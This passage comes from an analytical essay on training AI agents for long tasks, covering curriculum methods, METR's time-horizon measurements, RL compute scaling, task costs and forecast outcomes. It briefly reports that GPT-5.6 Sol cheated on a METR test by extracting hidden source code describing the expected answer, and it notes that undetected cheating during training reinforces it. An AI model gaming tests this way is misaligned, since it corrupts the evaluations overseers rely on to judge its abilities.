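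Short practice failed more clearly in *State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer* (2026). A model with 1.7 billion parameters, trained on worked examples of workflows of length 4, completed 20 of 20 at that length but only 5 of 20 at length 8 and none at length 16. Models of the same size trained on examples of matching length completed all 20 at length 8 and 17 of 20 at length 16. The first model was therefore large enough for the longer workflows but had not learned to complete them from the shorter ones.

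Both of these training experiments used small models, and the second used imitation instead of RL. Schulman warned against drawing conclusions from such cases, because a larger model may learn a general method where a small one memorises. Even so, the results suggest that starting with short tasks and moving to longer ones works better than training on short tasks alone.

### Lengthening tasks gradually

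Motwani and colleagues also offer a mathematical explanation of why this works. In their simplified model, the ratio of learning signal to noise is proportional to N × s, where N is the number of attempts and s is the pass rate. If a model gets each step right half the time, it completes a ten-step task about once in 1,000 attempts and a twenty-step task about once in a million. The number of attempts needed to train directly on long tasks therefore grows exponentially with task length.

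If the developer instead trains the model on one step until it rarely fails, then on two steps, and so on, the pass rate stays high and the number of attempts needed for each update grows only in proportion to the task's length. Rewarding every correct step gives the same improvement. In Douglas's terms, a well-ordered series of tasks can replace some of the human effort that would go into intermediate rewards. The proof assumes that the model keeps its earlier skills and that each further step draws on separate parts of the model, which is unlikely to be exactly true. It also exaggerates the benefit for a model that can already complete a long task fairly often.

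The savings may be in data more than in computing. In the study, a model trained on many short chains and few long ones did about as well as one trained on equal numbers of each, but it needed more training tokens overall. That tradeoff is worthwhile if long tasks are expensive to write, but not if computing is the main constraint.

*KLong* (2026) applies a similar idea to agents whose tasks can take more than 12 hours, which the paper describes as too long for ordinary RL. The model first learns to imitate long transcripts cut into pieces. RL then begins with a short time limit on each task, which the developers raise in stages. At each stage, the model makes several attempts at a task within the limit, and training compares their rewards much as GRPO does. With a two-hour limit, a laboratory could fit up to twelve rounds of attempts into a day, compared with two rounds of twelve hours.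 The method depends on a grader that can tell good unfinished work from bad, because otherwise every attempt that ran out of time would get the same score. The last stages are also still slow if the limit reaches the full length of the task.

*Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (Dang, Just and Jia, 2026) reports that shortening the transcripts agents learn to imitate saves training time. The agents worked through a computer's command line, and the transcripts came from a stronger model. Training on only the first 12,000 tokens of each transcript took 30 per cent less time than training on 16,000, and the agents solved more tasks (29 against 26). Agents trained on very short extracts tended to stop too early, while those trained on long ones tended to continue for too long.

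The researchers then trained a model on short extracts and continued training with only the longer extracts to which this model assigned the highest probability. Successful attempts rose from 110 to 126. With half of the long extracts, there were still 122 successes, and training took 23 per cent less time. These transcripts are short compared with the 700,000-token attempts used to train Qwen 3.8, and imitation doesn't require generating new attempts, so the percentages may not apply to RL at that scale.

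Developers can gradually lengthen episodes while also overlapping attempts, as in Alibaba's training, and rewarding milestones. They still have to wait for full-length attempts to finish, but they can do much of the training before they have to rely on them.

### Three replies to Patel

In his blog post *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, Zvi Mowshowitz argued that the two-hour wait in Patel's tax example was avoidable. A tax return consists of many smaller jobs, and a developer could train an agent on each with clear feedback. Most of the basic skills, such as clicking the right button and finding the right menu, take seconds and are easy to check. He also doubted that people often work for hours on something that nobody can verify along the way.

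This seems right for finding receipts and filling in boxes. It is less convincing for work that connects the parts, such as remembering on the last form what a supplier wrote in the first email. The results with chained mathematics problems suggest that such skills need separate practice. Mowshowitz's proposal would still shorten most of the training, and the developer could use full returns mainly to teach the agent to connect the parts.

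Greenblatt, whose cost estimates were lower than Mechanize's, agreed with much of Patel's essay (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2025) but not with its claim that RL is fundamentally unlike human learning. In a comment on the essay, he guessed that people learn on the job mostly by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting. RL could work the same way. Models were worse than people at judging their own work reliably and at learning from few examples, but he regarded these as differences of degree, and both abilities were improving.

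Greenblatt expected laboratories to make up for inefficient learning by building many environments, using a lot of computing where feedback is scarce, and sharing what one model learns with every copy. He estimated that a human brain performs perhaps 3 × 10^23 operations in a lifetime, and he expected training runs to reach 10^27 soon, about 3,000 times as many. On these figures, a laboratory could produce a highly capable model even with very inefficient learning. The argument is weaker for skills that only one employer needs and for tasks whose results take months to arrive. Greenblatt also thought AI might automate AI research before it learned on the job as efficiently as the best people.

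Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the scenario *AI 2027*, also replied to the essay and mostly agreed with it. He disagreed mainly about continual learning, which he thought had even odds of arriving by the end of 2028, four years before Patel's date. He expected AI to surpass the best human programmers around early 2028 and then speed up research, so that advances that might otherwise take until 2032 would come that same year. In *AI 2027*, developers go through a clumsy intermediate stage of retraining a model every week, and later every day, partly on data from its work, before they find something better.

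Kokotajlo thought that Patel's tax agent would arrive at roughly the same time as his own superhuman programmer. The programmer might need to handle month-long tasks and the tax agent only week-long ones, but he expected AI to progress from one length to the other in less than a year if task lengths kept growing at the same rate. A month is about four times as long as a week, so this assumes a doubling at least every six months. In his reply, he made no separate allowance for the cost of training on longer tasks. His extrapolation includes that cost only to the extent that it had already slowed progress. The evidence in mid-2025 came from tasks that took people minutes or hours, so it could not show whether tasks lasting weeks would be harder to train on.

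## What the spending and the results show

If long episodes hold agents back, as Patel argued, agents should improve more slowly as their tasks get longer, especially once laboratories can no longer multiply a small RL budget. Douglas and Bricken's view implies steady improvement at a cost laboratories can afford. By December 2026 there was good evidence about the improvement, at least in software, but much less about the cost, because laboratories publish little about their training budgets.

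### From an hour to a week

METR derives its time horizon from a fitted curve, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. For most tasks, it pays skilled professionals to attempt the work and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. It then runs an agent on each task six times and fits a logistic curve to the results:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, and β sets how steeply success declines on longer tasks. The horizon, h, is the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time. If β were 1, a model with a 12-hour horizon would succeed at least 80 per cent of the time only on tasks of three hours or less.

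*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., March 2025) introduced the measure and found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026 METR re-estimated the trend with 228 tasks instead of 170. The long-run doubling time stayed the same, but the estimate for models released since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR thought the new tasks probably had a slightly different mix of difficulty, so part of the apparent acceleration depends on the choice of tasks.

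| Model | Released | Horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5–1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2–3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2–8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3–66 hours |
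| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | about a work week | – |

The figures up to Claude Opus 4.5 come from METR's January revision. METR first put Claude Opus 4.6 at 14.5 hours, then corrected a mistake in its curve fitting on 3 March. Two days later Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gave the figure of about 12 hours. Cotra, who had by then joined METR, warned against taking the number literally because the test had too few very long tasks. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

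In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, which uses far longer tasks than before. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that horizons now double every 3.6 months. The table also implies a doubling about every 3.6 months, since going from one hour to forty in 19 months takes 5.3 doublings.

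The rate at which time horizons grow is more trustworthy than the individual horizons. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks in its January set that take eight hours or more, and most human times in the November set are also estimates. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026) tested how uncertainty about human times affects METR's results. A plausible systematic error in those times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation tested. The rate could still be biased if METR had stronger people attempt the harder tasks.

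Cheating is another problem. When METR (2026) tried to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the result depended heavily on how METR scored attempts in which the model had exploited the test. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

Even with these uncertainties, there is no sign that progress on software tasks slowed as the tasks lengthened from an hour to a week. There was no sudden leap either. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) reports having seen reasonably strong arguments that a large increase in RL could bring an eight-hour horizon by August 2025. Models passed eight hours about six months later, after steady growth.

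### What the horizon leaves out

The horizon measures how long tasks take people, so a fortyfold increase does not mean that training episodes became forty times longer. Some of the skill may come from pre-training, practice on shorter tasks or better scaffolding. Laboratories may also have kept the trend going by spending much more, so it does not show that training stayed cheap. Progress might have been even faster if long attempts had cost nothing.

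METR's results for GPT-5 may help explain why longer tasks did not become unmanageable. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each attempt were a coin toss, six attempts at a task would all end the same way only 3 per cent of the time. So GPT-5's failures were mostly not the random slips that the "nines of reliability" arithmetic assumes. It seems to have lacked particular skills that some tasks required. Repeating a long task that the model always fails would teach it nothing under GRPO, but a laboratory may be able to teach the missing skill with a shorter exercise.

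METR's standard tasks are also the kind that suits RL best. They are self-contained and well specified, and a program can grade them. For the November update, METR added work that requires judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But they are improving. Claude Opus 5.5 was "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, while models a year earlier were clearly below it.

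Epoch AI likewise found that progress had accelerated mainly on measures of programming and mathematics, where checking is automatic. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

Length alone does not explain these weaknesses. Models can now often complete week-long programming projects, and designing an evaluation need not take longer than that. The lack of an automatic grader seems to matter more. Some work has both problems. When a laboratory chooses a research direction, for example, it may wait months to learn whether the choice was good. These weaknesses fit Patel's later argument, about work that nobody can rehearse, better than his original one, about two-hour attempts.

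Faisal also reports a much more pessimistic estimate by the author and investor Ramez Naam, who used internal data published by OpenAI and Google DeepMind. At 80 per cent success, Naam put the horizon for real work at about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 and 41 times longer, or about five and eleven hours. Naam found that the gap had roughly tripled since June. METR's horizon would have grown about 2.6-fold in that time, so his figures imply that models had not improved at real work in five months, which is hard to believe. Employees probably give better models harder tasks, which would hold down the success rate even as the models improve.

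### The end of cheap growth in RL

At first, laboratories could increase RL enormously for very little money because they had started with so little RL. OpenAI used about ten times as much RL compute for o3 as for o1. Ord's October 2025 essay *How Well Does RL Scale?* assumes, for illustration, that RL added 1 per cent to the cost of pre-training o1. The table extends his example.

| RL computing relative to pre-training | Total training computing (pre-training = 1) | Effect of a further tenfold increase in RL on the total |
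|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.01 | × 1.09 |
| 10% | 1.1 | × 1.8 |
| 100% | 2 | × 5.5 |
| 1,000% | 11 | × 9.2 |

By July 2025 xAI seemed to have reached the third row. A chart at the launch of Grok 4 suggested that the company had used as much computing for RL as for pre-training. Ord thought that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were probably not far behind. In May 2025 Epoch AI had argued that tenfold increases in RL computing every few months could continue only until RL caught up with the largest training runs, perhaps within a year. After that, RL computing could grow only about as fast as training computing overall, which was then increasing roughly fourfold a year.

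Ord also estimated how much the extra computing improves results, using OpenAI's charts of o1's accuracy on the AIME mathematics competition. When the model used 100 times more computing to answer (inference), its accuracy rose from roughly 20 to 80 per cent. When OpenAI used 100 times more for RL training, accuracy rose only from about 33 to 66 per cent. At that rate, going from 20 to 80 per cent would take 10,000 times more RL computing. A later chart fits this fairly well, with accuracy rising from about 26 to 88 per cent over a 10,000-fold increase in RL computing that spanned the training of o1 and o3. In general, RL computing had to grow by twice as many orders of magnitude as inference computing for the same improvement.

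Longer episodes are one possible reason for the twofold difference that Ord found. RL teaches models to reason at greater length, so later attempts in a training run use more computing than earlier ones. If the length of an attempt grows in proportion to the number of training steps so far, total computing grows with the square of the number of steps, and 100 times the computing gives only 10 times the steps. This would produce exactly the difference Ord found if accuracy depends on the number of steps in the same way as on the computing used to answer. Both assumptions are guesses, and attempts cannot keep getting longer at that rate if the tasks stay the same.

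Ord also estimated that an improvement as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take about a million times more RL. He thought laboratories might manage one more tenfold increase beyond GPT-5, which would be "the end of the line for cheap RL-scaling". His cost arithmetic is sound, but his estimate of how much RL improves models relies on a few charts from one company. OpenAI had removed the computing figures from the o1 charts, and the main results came from a mathematics competition rather than long agent tasks. The charts also provide little evidence about better algorithms, which can get more from the same amount of computing.

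Progress since then suggests that better methods matter a great deal. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, reviewing internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees, for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, the month of Ord's essay. It would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

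Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives as its main evidence a score that combines many benchmarks, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Including other developers' models reduced the figure to 1.4. METR was confident that faster growth in the computing used for training had not caused the acceleration, and it guessed that about 80 per cent of the current speed-up came from AI helping with the research.

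This is strong evidence against a general slowdown from the cost of RL, though it does not isolate long episodes. The computing Anthropic uses for training may have kept growing at its earlier rate, and the company may have moved more of it into RL. METR probably knows whether this happened. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's statement that Anthropic shared metrics on RL and on the computing used in each area of training. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including details of bottlenecks. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises METR's conclusion as no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, but the public does not have the numbers that would show what long episodes cost.

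### Good tasks may be scarcer than computing

Laboratories also have to obtain the tasks. In August 2025, Mechanize predicted that laboratories would be paying a few thousand dollars per task within a year. Barber and Denain's interviews for Epoch AI, published in January 2026, suggested that most tasks still cost less than that, between $200 and $2,000, though prices could occasionally reach $20,000. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic was discussing spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year.

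At these prices, a task can cost about as much as the computing needed to train on it. Suppose a laboratory buys a task for $1,000 and uses it in five training runs, at the $168 per run estimated earlier for Alibaba's training. The computing costs $840, which brings the total to $1,840. Halving the price of tokens would reduce that total by only 23 per cent. Computing would make up most of the total for tasks with much longer attempts, or for cheap tasks that a laboratory reuses many times.

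METR's own difficulties suggest that good long tasks are hard to produce however much is spent. METR increased its number of tasks lasting eight hours or longer from 14 to 31, yet only weeks later its *Progress Report* (2026) described the enlarged set as nearly saturated. Laboratories need far more tasks than METR does, and their graders must also withstand models that look for loopholes. METR gets a misleading score when GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on a test, but if a grader misses cheating during training, the training makes the model more likely to cheat again.

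Together with METR's finding about computing, this suggests that good tasks were often scarcer than computing power in 2026. Mechanize had argued this, and its business depends on it being true. Coding agents can help build environments, which may ease the shortage, but they are less likely to help with work where people disagree about what a good result is.

### Forecasts and outcomes

Computer use, where Patel and Douglas disagreed most directly, has improved a good deal. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0, a computer-use test, at roughly 40 minutes per task, while GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 65.7 per cent at roughly 75 minutes. Patel was right that such attempts take a long time, but the newer model did better in about half the time. OpenAI's demonstrations include filling in a Form 1040, the American individual tax return, though Patel's test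 was much broader.

At least for software, the growth of METR's horizon looks like the clear, rapid improvement that Erdil said would change his mind. By his standard, it is a reason to expect capable agents sooner than he did.

| Forecast | Made | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Douglas: agents do close to a junior engineer's day of work by the end of 2025 | May 2025 | Roughly right for well-specified tasks; Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours |
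| Douglas: agents make a series of edits in Photoshop by May 2026 | May 2025 | Plausible from general computer-use scores, which do not test this directly |
| Douglas: agents handle company expense reports by the end of 2026 | May 2025 | Likely; GPT-6 Astra fills in online forms and updates customer records |
| Cotra: the longest horizon reaches about 24 hours by the end of 2026 | January 2026 | Too low; GPT-6 Astra reached about a work week |
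| Patel: even odds that an agent can do a small business's taxes by 2028 | June 2025 | Open; GPT-6 Astra can fill in a tax form |
| Erdil: AI can do every remote job around 2045 | April 2025 | Open; progress in software has been fast, and slower in work that needs judgement |
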